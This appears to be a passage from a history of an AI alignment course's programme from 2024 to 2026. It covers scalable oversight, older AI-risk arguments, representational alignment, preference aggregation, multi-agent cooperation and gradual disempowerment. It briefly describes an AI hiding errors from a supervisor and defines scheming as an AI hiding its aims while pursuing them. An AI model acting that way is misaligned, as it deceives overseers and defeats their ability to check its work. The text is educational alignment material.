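Another topic in 2025 was scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise work they could not easily check alone. For example, a person may be unable to find an error in a long program written by an AI, but able to confirm one that a second AI points out. Like learning from comparisons, this relies on work being easier to judge than to do. It works less well if both AIs make the same mistakes, or if the second has an incentive to hide them.

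In 2026, the organisers planned to revisit three older arguments for AI risk and compare them with a decade of evidence. The arguments concerned mesa-optimisation, scheming (an AI hiding its aims from people while working towards them) and discontinuities (sudden jumps in what AI can do). The worry about discontinuities is that safety methods that worked on one system would fail on the next before anyone had time to improve them.

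### Theory and systems of many agents

Theory remained on the programme. In 2024 the organisers contrasted it with "prosaic" approaches, which focus on current systems, and hoped it would give a deeper understanding that also applied to later systems. The 2025 programme included theories of agency and bounded rationality, both close to subjects taught in 2018, but now part of a wider attempt to understand alignment in settings with both people and AIs.

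One theoretical topic in 2026 was representational alignment, the study of whether different systems come to represent the world in similar ways. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks do so increasingly as they become more capable, even if they are trained on different kinds of data. For example, a network trained on pictures might represent cats and dogs similarly and lorries very differently. If a network trained only on text represents the words "cat" and "dog" similarly and "lorry" very differently, the two networks' representations match for these three concepts. Researchers can compare thousands of such similarities to measure how closely two networks match overall.

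The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect some agreement between human and AI concepts. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, but many predictions about it need only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Different minds that need to make those predictions would tend to discover the same quantities. If concepts such as harm or consent are natural in this way, an AI may learn something close to the human versions, which would make it easier to tell the AI what people want. But an AI that understood harm very well could still have a goal that led it to cause harm.

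The 2024 programme also covered the question of what an AI should be aligned to when many people have a stake in its actions. Suppose three people rank three plans. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each plan loses a majority vote to one of the others. An AI could learn everyone's preferences perfectly and still need a further rule for choosing a plan.

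The 2025 programme covered multi-agent dynamics and cooperation, and its speakers included Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Problems can arise even if every AI serves its own user well. For example, two companies might fish in the same lake, each with an AI that decides how much to catch. If both hold back, each company earns 3. If one overfishes while the other holds back, the first earns 4 and the second earns 0. If both overfish, each earns 1. Overfishing earns a company more whatever the other does, so if each AI maximises its owner's earnings, both companies overfish and earn 1 instead of 3. Making each AI more loyal to its owner would not help, but a binding agreement between the companies could.

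That year the programme also had a section on strategy, which covered topics such as AI governance, economic models and how soon powerful AI might arrive. Another topic was gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence little by little as AI takes over their roles. For example, governments now depend on people to work and pay taxes, which gives people some power over them. If AI did most of the work, a government could keep its income while giving less attention to its citizens, even if no AI disobeyed an order. The 2026 programme extended the question to society as a whole. Under the heading of complex systems alignment, it covered people, AIs and institutions, and the question of how a civilisation with AGI could be aligned.
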